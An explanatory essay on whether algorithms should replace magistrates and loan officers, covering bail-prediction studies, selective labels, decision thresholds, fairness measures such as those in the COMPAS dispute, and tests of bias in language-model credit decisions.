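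Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two kinds of ruling, avoids this problem. The invented tree above correctly predicts 105 of its magistrate's 125 personal bonds and 230 of the 275 secured bonds. That is about 84% of each, so its balanced accuracy is also about 84%. Predicting a secured bond every time would be right for all the secured bonds and wrong for all the personal ones, giving a balanced accuracy of 50%. Magistrate 4's final tree scores 93% on this measure, and for most magistrates the balanced figure is close to the raw one. The final trees therefore do more than predict the more common ruling every time, although balanced accuracy doesn't correct for the removed cases.

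The researchers don't describe testing the trees on new rulings, so the trees' scores come from the same cases used to build them. Magistrate 2's tree used every available endpoint, with fewer than 20 cases at each, and still got 23% of the rulings wrong. The results suggest that a few recorded facts predict a large share of bail rulings in Harris County, and that some magistrates are far more predictable than others.

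### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) started the modern debate about experts and formulas, gave an example of how a good formula can fail. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he goes almost every week. Anyone who learns that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but a person recognises at once that this one matters.

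Many of the cases removed from the Harris County data look like broken legs. Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of them and found an explanation for every one. Some were form errors, such as ticking more than one type of bond. In others, the magistrate knew something outside the county's records, such as that a defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. The rest depended on details missing from the data. For example, two men faced the same charge of assaulting a family member. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, while the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. Only the first got a personal bond, but their crimes looked alike in the data.

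The researchers call all of this noise in the data. That term is fair for a wrongly ticked box but odd for the two assaults, where the magistrate used relevant information that the program lacked. It is also not so surprising that all 100 cases had an explanation, since a careful reader can find an unrecorded detail in most files. The researchers do not report reading a similar sample of the cases that the trees predicted correctly.

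People can spot exceptions that a formula misses, but they also see exceptions where there are none. Meehl's example is easy because everyone agrees that a broken leg will keep someone from going to the cinema. A magistrate may be just as sure that a defendant's manner in court is decisive, and be wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges in its bail data did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

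### Models of loan officers

In the 1970s Robert Libby asked 43 American loan officers to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using only five financial ratios for each firm. He then fitted a linear model to each officer's answers. Dawes reports that the officers classified about 74% of the firms correctly on average and their models about 72%, a difference of roughly one firm in 60. But 77% of the officers were more accurate than their own models.

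This was an unusual result. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) had set out the conditions under which a model of an expert will predict better than the expert. In his own data, models of 26 of 29 clinical psychologists did better than the psychologists at telling neurosis from psychosis. Goldberg reanalysed Libby's figures and found that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, 72% of the models beat their officers. The officers' answers had not changed, so whether the models did better depended on how the researcher prepared the five ratios. Libby's task also gave officers no chance to discover "broken legs", the unusual facts that a formula leaves out, because they could not ring a firm and ask why its cash had fallen.

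A model of an expert's decisions can predict better than the expert because people apply their own policies inconsistently. A loan officer who usually treats heavy debt as a bad sign may overlook it late in the day, whereas the model gives it the same weight every time. Dawes tested whether the expert's particular weights matter by replacing them with random ones, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction. In Goldberg's data, the psychologists' predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the later diagnosis, compared with 0.31 for models of the psychologists and 0.30 for the random models. The psychologists' particular weights therefore added almost nothing. They contributed by knowing which facts to look at and whether each was a good or a bad sign.

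More recent work uses real lending decisions. At a large American commercial bank, a scorecard gives each business borrower a preliminary rating from 1 (safe) to 15 (risky), and a manager then sets the final rating. In *Managers versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) trained models on 37,449 of these ratings, and the models reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy.

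Those models relied partly on judgements that managers had already made. The inputs included coded answers to questions such as how a firm's management had responded to a downturn, which a person had to assess first. The inputs also included the scorecard rating, which managers often left unchanged. Of the loans that the scorecard rated 9, managers kept 7,671 at that level, moved 3,133 up to 10 or 11, and moved 1,304 down to 7 or 8. The ratings also covered only 4,414 firms, an average of more than eight ratings each, and it is easier to predict the next rating of a familiar firm than the first rating of a new one.

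The most informative study, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020), examines a Chinese lender that made small unsecured loans to businesses. The lender's computer system assigned borrowers to loan officers at random, so each officer saw a similar mix. The study fitted a separate model to each of 28 officers to predict the size of the loans they approved. The models used the 70 recorded facts that the officers could see, including age, credit history and accounting figures. They left out anything officers learned from photographs of the business or from phone calls to the borrower, the borrower's family or co-workers.

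Liu then examined the difference between the amount an officer lent and the amount the model predicted. Loans tended to be more profitable when the officer had lent more than predicted. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these differences went with a profit rate about 1.5% higher. The differences therefore reflect something about the borrower and not only the officer's mood or carelessness, although Liu accepts that they contain some human noise. A lender that replaced these officers with models of their decisions would lose the information they gather by telephone.

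### What a good fit shows about reasons

Paul Hoffman, who modelled expert judgements in 1960, called such a model *paramorphic*. Dawes explains that Hoffman meant a weighted average can simulate a judge's answers even though the judge never calculates one. The Harris County trees show that a model can fit a magistrate's decisions without describing the reasoning behind them. Magistrate 1's decisions could be fitted almost equally well by 1,188 different trees. For Magistrate 17, one good tree included the defendant's age, while another left out age and included whether the defendant had a medical condition. At most one of those two trees can describe how the magistrate reasoned, and perhaps neither does.

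The study's most troubling result is that, for 12 of the 21 magistrates, whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 facts that contributed most to predicting the rulings. This is a good reason to investigate these magistrates, but it does not establish that race influenced their rulings, because race may be correlated with something missing from the data. Conversely, a decision tree that uses only warrants and earlier charges could accurately predict the rulings of a magistrate who was influenced by race, if warrants and charges differ between racial groups.

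English bail decisions are a clearer example of rulings that are easy to predict for a bad reason. Dhami's *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (2001) reports three studies of how magistrates choose between unconditional bail, bail with conditions, and custody. An article of the same title, written with Peter Ayton, found that a simple tree that considers a few facts in a fixed order modelled the decisions accurately. Dhami then compared two models in two courts for *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*. A simple rule of thumb predicted the decisions better than a model that combined the relevant facts as due process would require. The magistrates were "passing the buck" by relying on earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench. Those decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

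An algorithm trained on these rulings would learn to copy the prosecutor too, and would score highly for doing so. But judges should be somewhat predictable, because people need to know roughly what a court will do. A magistrate who follows the law consistently will be easy to predict, so the percentage of rulings that a formula matches does not show whether a magistrate is following the law or copying the prosecutor.

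### Noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgements that ought to be identical. Bias is an average error in one direction, and noise is scatter. For a judgement with a correct numerical answer, the two combine as

average squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose an applicant's true chance of default is 9%, and three loan officers put it at 5%, 9% and 13%. Their average is right, so there is no bias, but there is noise of about 3.3 percentage points. The officers' mistakes do not cancel out for the applicant, because only one of them handles her file.

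Kahneman and his co-authors distinguish several kinds of noise. *Level noise* arises when one judge is stricter overall than another. *Stable pattern noise* arises when judges respond differently to particular kinds of case; for example, one may be harder on young defendants and another on repeat offenders. *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, who might rule differently on the same file on a Monday and a Friday.

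The direct way to measure noise is to give several people the same case. The book describes a 1974 exercise in which fifty American federal judges proposed sentences for identical hypothetical defendants. For one heroin dealer, the sentences ranged from one year to ten. Real bail hearings cannot be repeated like this, so Manchanda and colleagues matched each ruling with rulings in similar cases, giving more weight to important facts such as age and the type of offence. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike 76% of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing.

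Two rulings picked at random would agree 50% of the time if the two outcomes were equally common, but if magistrates require a secured bond in 82.5% of cases, they will agree about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). By that standard, 76% agreement does not show much consistency, and 55% is so low that the matched cases probably contained more personal bonds than the full set. The researchers had also removed the rulings that broke each magistrate's pattern, which probably raised the 76%. And the cases were "similar" only in the data, where the two family assaults looked alike. The gap between the two percentages is better evidence than either one alone, since missing details should affect both comparisons. But the gap may partly reflect different caseloads, since a program that guessed the magistrate from the facts of a case was right 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance.

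Some of the gap seems to be stable pattern noise. The trees for Magistrates 4 and 9 gave opposite predictions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. If these trees are a fair guide, the 22-year-old's chance of being released depends heavily on which magistrate is on duty, a difference that no feature of his case explains.

This is a serious problem for anyone who defends human judgement on the ground that it treats each defendant as an individual. Some variation results from attention to detail, as with the two assaults, but that does not justify variation that depends on which magistrate is on duty. The defendant usually cannot detect this second kind, because he sees only his own hearing. Defenders can reply that the law leaves magistrates some discretion, so two different rulings may both be permissible. That may excuse each magistrate, but it gives the man no reason why he should be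 in jail when the next magistrate would have sent him home.

Inconsistency among magistrates does not by itself justify using an algorithm, because a consistent rule can still be a bad one. A rule that jailed everyone would be consistent, as would an algorithm that gave both of the men charged with family assault the same bond even though their cases were very different. Courts can also reduce noise in other ways. Manchanda and colleagues, who do not advocate replacing judges, suggest training and standard guidelines based on the patterns they found. A county that wanted to copy its magistrates would first have to choose which ones. It could not copy both Magistrate 4 and Magistrate 9 on defendants under 25, and averaging all 21 magistrates might produce a policy that none of them holds.

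## Predicting outcomes and choosing the threshold

A county can train an algorithm on whether released defendants missed court or were arrested again, rather than on its magistrates' past decisions. The strongest case for replacing magistrates starts from the possibility that such an algorithm predicts these outcomes better than they do. If it does, a county that uses it could jail fewer people who would have caused no trouble and release fewer who would miss court or be arrested again.

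### Bail in New York City

The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which compared New York judges with an algorithm trained on the records of people arrested in the city between 2008 and 2013. According to Winter's *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (2022), the dataset covered 758,027 defendants, and the researchers tested the algorithm on more than 100,000 different cases. The algorithm used each person's criminal record, the current charge and other facts that the judge also had. Training built a small decision tree, then another to correct the first one's mistakes, and so on, and the algorithm combined all the trees to make its prediction.

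In the researchers' simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, though every category fell, including violent crime. Racial disparities could also shrink. According to Winter, the low end of the researchers' range was 14.4% less crime or 18.5% less jailing.

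*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, describes the judges' errors. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as defendants with a risk of 48%. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for minor offences and detain low-risk people facing serious charges. Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did. Goldberg had similarly found that a model of his clinical psychologists' judgements outperformed the psychologists.

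### The people nobody released

These gains are simulated, and the simulation had to account for missing outcomes in the data. Nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released, or whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because earlier decisions determined which cases have a known outcome, or label.

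Missing outcomes affect some comparisons more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to automate its decisions. If a loan officer had approved someone the algorithm would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right. If the officer had refused someone the algorithm would have approved, there was no loan, so no record. The company could easily check whether a stricter algorithm would save money, but not whether a more lenient one would lose it.

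Filling the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record can make the algorithm look better than it is. A judge may have jailed one of two men with identical records because of something the data leave out, such as a gang tattoo. If the judge was right to treat the tattoo as a sign of risk, the jailed man was a greater risk than the released one, and assuming that they would have behaved alike underestimates the risk of releasing him.

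Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges in New York, where cases reach judges more or less at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers have the algorithm pick out the ten people with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90. If six of those ten missed court, jailing all ten would leave 80 people free and 12 missed court dates, three fewer than under the strict judge. Because the lenient judge released all 90, the researchers know who missed court and do not have to guess.

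This method doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For them, the researchers ran simulations under different assumptions about how much the judges' unrecorded information mattered. The evidence that jailing could fall by 41.9% is therefore weaker than the evidence that strict judges jail the wrong people, because such a reduction would require releasing people whom judges had detained.

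A judge may also have aims that the algorithm ignores, so an apparent mistake may be deliberate. This is less of a problem for bail in New York, where judges are legally supposed to consider risk and leave punishment for later. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that the gains would remain even if judges were making allowance for a defendant's job or marriage.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that he found an algorithm would improve matters if it took over the decisions where these judges make such mistakes. If it took over every decision, the result could be better or worse, depending on how a city weighs liberty against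 crime.

### Tools that courts already have

A court cannot assume that the product it buys will perform like the New York algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most risk tools in use are older statistical formulas, and they could identify only one real machine-learning system, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Researchers usually rate such tools by the *area under the curve* (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who will miss court than to a randomly chosen person who will not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. In one systematic review, six American pretrial tools, including the PSA, scored between 0.64 and 0.73. A tool with an AUC of 0.7 gives the higher score to the wrong person in three out of ten such pairs.

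The PSA did worse than a human in the best experiment so far. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the PSA's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases and decided alone in the rest. In each case, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, the equivalent of Houston's personal bond.

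The researchers again had to deal with selective labels when they estimated how the PSA would have done by itself. In 195 of the 943 cases that the judge decided alone, the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge released the person without it, so the outcome was visible. In another 89, the judge required cash bail but the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved without cash bail. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results that the PSA could have had, using both halves of the trial to narrow the range. They could still conclude that the PSA alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it, without identifying significantly more of the people who would go on to miss court or offend.

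The county's decision grid may be partly at fault, since the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of those 943 cases and the judge imposed it in only 25%. A more lenient grid would have produced fewer needless recommendations of cash bail from the same scores. The experiment tested a score and a policy together, so it does not establish that the judge was better at telling who was risky. It also used interim data from a single county, covering about 40% of the cases in the full trial.

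The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes overall. Current models are far more capable, but they would have the same dozen facts, and better reasoning cannot supply the information missing from them.

*Psychological AI* cites a finding that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, predicts no better than untrained, poorly paid online workers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi doubt that this comparison is fair. The workers learned immediately after each prediction whether they had been right, and people did considerably worse in studies without such feedback. The workers also read a short list of relevant facts, while a judge has to find those facts among police reports, victims' statements and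 lawyers' speeches.

### Loans by person and by machine

Lenders can run cleaner tests than courts because they can randomly assign applications to a person or a machine and see which loans are repaid. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report such an experiment with car loans. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than those handled by human underwriters, who assess applications and set terms. An earlier version of the study reports a sample of 140,000 randomly assigned applications.

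Underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did much worse as loans grew riskier and more complex, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable. This contradicts the common assumption that machines should take the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people. The gap was also wider where underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with their employer's, so some of their failures may have been due more to incentives than to skill.

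Profit measures success only for the lender. Jansen and colleagues found that the algorithm's loans carried higher interest rates, which accounted for some of the extra profit but did not benefit borrowers. Random assignment also cannot show whether refused applicants would have repaid. A lender could have a low default rate even if it turned away many reliable people.

Other experiments suggest that people know things about borrowers that a score leaves out. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplied credit scores to a large group of lenders, and gave a randomly chosen half of them a slider to adjust the score using their own knowledge. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that when lenders used the slider to depart from the recommended credit limit, late payments fell by more and customers placed bigger orders. The lenders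 were adjusting a score they had been given, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without it, but it does show that the score alone was not the best available judgement.

According to the presentation *The value of Man in AI and Man*, staff at a lender in Zhejiang, China, decided small-business loans alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model decided them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have made the decisions with the model's recommendation in front of them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that officers add more profit to the model's recommendations when the decision draws on more "soft" information, which does not fit easily into a form. They add less when their interests conflict with the company's. The lender presumably brought officers back because it expected them to be worth their pay, but that decision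 does not show whether they are.

These results are more consistent than they first appear. The case for replacing human judgement is strong where the record contains nearly all the relevant facts. Car loans are numerous and similar, and an applicant's record contains most of what a lender can find out. With a small business, a lender can learn more by talking to the owner, customers and suppliers.

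Researchers have also begun to test language models as underwriters. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Prahallad (2026) gave a language model a few worked examples and asked it to predict which credit-card customers would default. It identified 47% of the defaulters, more than any other single model in the test. But it ranked customers by risk less accurately than a random forest, a conventional model built from many decision trees (an AUC of 0.72 against 0.79). When Prahallad added the random forest's estimate to the prompt, the language model's AUC rose to 0.78, with most of the gain coming from the random forest.

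*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler first attempt that did much worse. Researchers told a GPT model to imagine being the borrower and predict its own repayment, and the AUC was 50.5%, about the same as chance. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) likewise found that language models given no training examples were less accurate than a conventional tree-based model. Specialised systems do better. *LendNova* (2026) reports that a language model built for credit data came within 3.63% of an industry model's AUC, and could be cheaper to run because it reads the raw text instead of ready-made data that lenders have to license. A lender with good repayment records would currently gain little accuracy by using a chatbot to make its decisions.

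### From a probability to a decision

However good a prediction is, it leaves open what to do. Let *p* be the probability that things will go badly if the decision-maker says yes, meaning that the borrower defaults or the defendant misses court. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong grant, a yes to someone who then defaults or disappears. Let *M* be the cost of a wrong refusal, a no to someone who would have caused no trouble. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Then

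expected cost of granting = p × L

expected cost of refusing = (1 − p) × M

Refusing is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)M. Adding pM to both sides gives p(L + M) > M, so the decision should go against the person when

p > M / (L + M)

Suppose a car lender gains $500 from a loan the borrower repays and loses $4,500 on one that defaults. A wrong refusal forgoes the gain, so M is 500 and L is 4,500. The threshold is 500/5,000, or 0.10. The woman who wanted to replace her car had a 9% probability of default, so on these figures the lender should have approved her. On average, such a loan would earn 0.91 × $500 − 0.09 × $4,500, which is $50. Her lender refused everyone above 8%, so it must have expected smaller gains or larger losses, or it was turning away profitable customers.

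The calculation leaves out the harm that a refusal does to her. As D'Amour points out, a bad loan mostly hurts the lender, while a mistaken refusal mostly hurts the applicant. If being without a car would cost her $700, including that amount raises M to 1,200 and the threshold to about 0.21. To be consistent, we should also count the harm that a default would do to her, which raises L and lowers the threshold again. A private lender will usually leave both out unless a law or a regulator requires it to include them.

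In a bail case, the harm from a wrong decision has no market price. If one magistrate considers a wrong release four times as bad as a wrong detention, the threshold for detention is 1/(4 + 1), or 0.20. If another considers them equally bad, it is 0.50. The first magistrate would jail a man with a 30% chance of missing court and the second would release him, even though they agree on how risky he is.

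The assumption that correct decisions do no harm is also doubtful here. Three weeks in a cell are just as long for a man who would have missed court as for one who would not. If detention does harm M in either case, jailing him makes sense only when pL > M, or p > M/L. When L is four times M, this raises the threshold from 0.20 to 0.25. When L equals M, it raises the threshold from 0.50 to 1, so a magistrate would never jail anyone whose misconduct was less than certain. Neither formula is wrong, but choosing between them requires deciding whether the suffering of someone who would have broken the rules counts, which data cannot settle.

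The answer can even affect how an algorithm compares with a judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how their comparison in Dane County changes with the ratio M/L. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better than the PSA if a needless demand for cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. For new violent crime, a ratio of 0.35 was enough. Below these values the data did not show which was better, and the PSA was not clearly ahead at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100. A magistrate who considers a wrong release four times as bad as a needless demand for cash bail has a ratio of 0.25, so this trial gives that magistrate no firm reason to prefer either.

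Virginia's sentencing tool raises the same difficulty. In a simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judges who always followed its advice on alternatives to prison would have locked up fewer people for less time, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The state legislature had introduced the tool to keep low-risk people out of prison, so judged by that aim the result would be a success, though someone who gives more weight to the additional victims could call it a failure.

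A threshold of 0.20 also requires the tool's probabilities to match actual outcomes, so that about a fifth of the people it puts at 20% have the bad outcome. This property is called *calibration*, and a tool can rank people well without having it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration, so a court that wants to apply the formula usually lacks the evidence it needs to rely on a tool's probabilities.

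### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from a Florida county. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were much more likely than white people to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS (now called Equivant), replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true, and the dispute led researchers to work out why.

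Three rates describe how often a tool is right or wrong about a group. The *predictive value* is the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend. The *miss rate* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. Northpointe relied on predictive value and ProPublica on the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The *base rate*, the share of people who reoffend, is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

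| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

The tool finds 60% of the reoffenders in each group, which is 300 people in A and 180 in B. Since 60% of all flags are correct, it must flag 500 people in A and 300 in B, so 200 and 120 of the flags are wrong. Those mistakes fall on 500 harmless people in group A but on 700 in group B. A harmless person in group A is therefore more than twice as likely to get a high-risk score. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *v* the predictive value and *m* the miss rate,

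false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If the predictive value v and the miss rate m are the same for both groups but the base rate b is not, the false positive rates must differ unless the tool's flags are never wrong. A designer can equalise the false positive rates by letting v or m differ between the groups. For example, to lower group A's false positive rate to 17% with the same predictive value, the tool would have to miss about 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%.

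This arithmetic applies to anyone who sorts people into two categories, including a magistrate who decides without an algorithm, so it is not an objection to algorithms in particular. But it does mean that no formula, however good, will be fair in every sense at once.

Whether equal predictive value matters more than equal false positive rates is a moral question with arguments on each side. A judge needs a high score to mean the same thing whoever receives it, which equal predictive value ensures. But a man who was never going to reoffend has little reason to care how reliable the flags are on average. He can object that he faced a greater risk of being wrongly flagged because of how other people in his group behave. A defender of the score can answer that it treated him the same as anyone else with his record, and that his group's false positive rate reflects its make-up rather than how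 he was treated.

The defender assumes that differences in base rates reflect differences in behaviour. Most studies measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which depend on where the police look as well as on what people do. If officers patrol one district twice as heavily, its residents may have a higher arrest rate without behaving any worse, and a score that accurately predicts arrests will reproduce the difference. Missed court dates are a better measure in this respect because the court records them for everyone.

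Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies in which pretrial tools were about as accurate for different racial groups, although three studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. They add that the review relied on predictive value, and that false positive rates might have been less reassuring.

Leaving a sensitive fact out of the formula does not solve the problem either. Risk tools generally exclude race but include age, and Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, so scores can still differ by race. Excluding sex can do harm, because women reoffend less than men with similar records, and a tool that ignores sex will overestimate women's risk.

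### Discrimination in automated credit

Lending raises the same conflict between measures, since default rates also differ between groups. Winter explains that discrimination law also distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination applies a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and it is lawful only if the rule serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. A credit model without race among its inputs avoids the direct kind, but it can still discriminate indirectly through a *proxy*, a fact such as a postcode that partly stands in for race.

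A gap in refusals between groups can have causes other than discrimination. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) examined American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019 and found that differences in credit score, debt and down payment accounted for roughly half of the gap between racial and ethnic groups. The other half might reflect illegal discrimination or facts missing from the data, though the study found that for several groups one missing fact as informative as the credit score would not be enough to explain it. The data do not separate human from automated decisions, so they cannot be used to judge either, but they do show how much inequality a model trained on past approvals could reproduce.

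Algorithms are easier to test than people because a researcher can submit the same application twice with one fact changed, which a loan officer would notice. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested several language models this way, using real mortgage applications. The models refused applications from areas with many minority residents more often than those from mostly white areas, even when the finances matched. Some also gave "Other" as the reason more often when refusing applicants from minority areas, which leaves an applicant with nothing to correct or dispute. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help. With such an instruction, one model began citing credit problems as a reason for refusal, although the prompt contained no credit history.

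Another study, with a different design, found a different bias. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts that described an applicant for a $10,000 loan. The applicant's finances stayed the same, including an income of $50,000 and a credit score of 680, while age, race, sex, citizenship and education varied. The models rated white men without degrees lowest. These prompts stated the applicant's race, which a real application would not normally do, whereas the mortgage study let the models infer it from the area. A model might overcorrect when a prompt contains the word "Black" and still give lower ratings to applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods. A lender therefore cannot predict which way a language model will be biased and has to test the model on the kind of application the lender receives.

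Selective labels make some of this discrimination hard to detect. A bank that has refused nearly everyone from one district has few repayment records from there. If its model overestimates the risk in that district, the bank will go on refusing people and never receive the repayments that would show the error. It could test the model by approving a few randomly chosen applicants who fall just short of the threshold and accepting some losses.

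### Who sets the values

Somebody has to set L and M and decide which outcome to predict and which measure of fairness to respect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, meaning that it depends on values and can't be settled by measurement. A data scientist who picks 0.50 because it is the software's default has treated both mistakes as equally bad, probably without meaning to. A lender's managers can reasonably set a threshold for the lender's own money within the law, but it is much less clear why a software company should decide how many harmless people a county may jail to prevent one missed court date.

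Defenders of algorithms reasonably reply that human judges set these values too, but never state them. A strict judge accepts more needless detentions to avoid wrongful releases, and a lenient judge does the opposite, but neither writes down a ratio. The values also vary between courtrooms, as the disagreements between Harris County's magistrates suggest. In New York, differences in values cannot fully explain why some judges jailed more defendants than others. A judge who differed only in having a lower threshold would jail the next-riskiest defendants. The stricter judges there jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, so much of the extra detention did little to improve safety.

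Winter argues that an algorithm would make such choices public. Officials in New York could see that they might release thousands more people without increasing crime, prevent thousands of crimes without jailing more people, or choose something in between. Voters could then object to the officials' choice. Judges deciding case by case never give the city these options.

However, a county has to insist on openness, because an algorithm can also hide the choice of threshold. In the Dane County study, the instructions to Llama 3 were to require cash bail if the risks were "too high" and to release the person if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high". They did not specify how high that was. The model's answers implied some threshold, but no judge, legislator or programmer had chosen it.

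A published threshold has its own drawback, because it treats every wrongful detention as equally harmful. After three weeks in jail, one man may lose his job and his flat while another loses neither. A county could add such facts to the formula, but it would have to decide in advance which ones count and how much weight to give each. A magistrate can learn about the job during the hearing and take it into account, but may also fail to ask about it.

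## Applying the law to the individual case

A threshold is a general rule, and any general rule will give a bad result in some case its makers did not foresee. A judge or loan officer who notices this can sometimes make an exception. Replacing that person with an algorithm would remove these exceptions, which would improve decisions only if the exceptions are bad ones. Researchers have recently begun to give judges and language models the same cases to see whether and when each departs from the law.

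### Rules and standards

A *rule* fixes in advance which facts decide a case, as a speed limit of 45 miles an hour does. A *standard* sets a general requirement and leaves someone to work out what it means in the circumstances. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, give the example of a grocery store that must take reasonable care to clean up spills but has no set time limit for doing so. The lender's 8% cut-off is a rule, while California's requirement that judges impose the least restrictive conditions that will work is a standard.

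People can look up a rule beforehand and know how it applies to them, but a rule ignores any differences between cases that it doesn't mention. A standard lets the people who apply it consider those differences, so they may also disagree about the result.

Even a rule needs interpreting. *Closing the Loop* (2026) recounts the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a sign that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle, a toy car or a tank intended as a war memorial. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Another philosopher, Neil MacCormick, held that simple deduction justifies a decision in a clear case (vehicles are banned and this is a vehicle, so it must stay out), but that a judge needs a further kind of justification when deduction fails.

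An ambulance that drives into the park to reach a collapsed child is certainly a vehicle, so the meaning of the rule is clear, but enforcing the rule would be absurd.

### Formalism, realism, equity and mercy

A *formalist* judge decides strictly by the legal rule and leaves it to the legislature to change a bad one, while a *realist* decides partly by what seems just or sensible in the case. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) separates how judges decide from how they should. For example, someone can believe that most judges are realists but wish that they were not.

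Formalists value predictability and distrust a judge's sense of justice because it may be prejudice. Realists answer that nobody can write a rule that works in every case, so somebody has to correct rules where they fail. Aristotle called this correction *equity*. He thought a judge should decide an unforeseen case as the lawmaker would have if present, so an equitable judge would let the ambulance in. A defendant can claim equity as a matter of justice, but not *mercy*, where the judge accepts that the rule fits and that the person deserves the penalty but imposes a lighter one anyway.

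The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller wrote a story in 1949 in which judges take all of these attitudes. Explorers trapped in a cave throw dice, then kill and eat the loser to survive. The survivors are tried under a law that prescribes death for anyone who wilfully takes a life. One judge argues from equity that the law's purpose does not extend to men in their position. Another upholds the sentence but hopes that the head of the government will show mercy. A third applies the words of the law and regards anything more as outside a judge's role.

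### A war crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which 31 American federal judges decided a simulated appeal at the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had given military support to forces that later attacked civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding their crimes. The appeal depended on whether the law required him to have directed his help specifically at those crimes.

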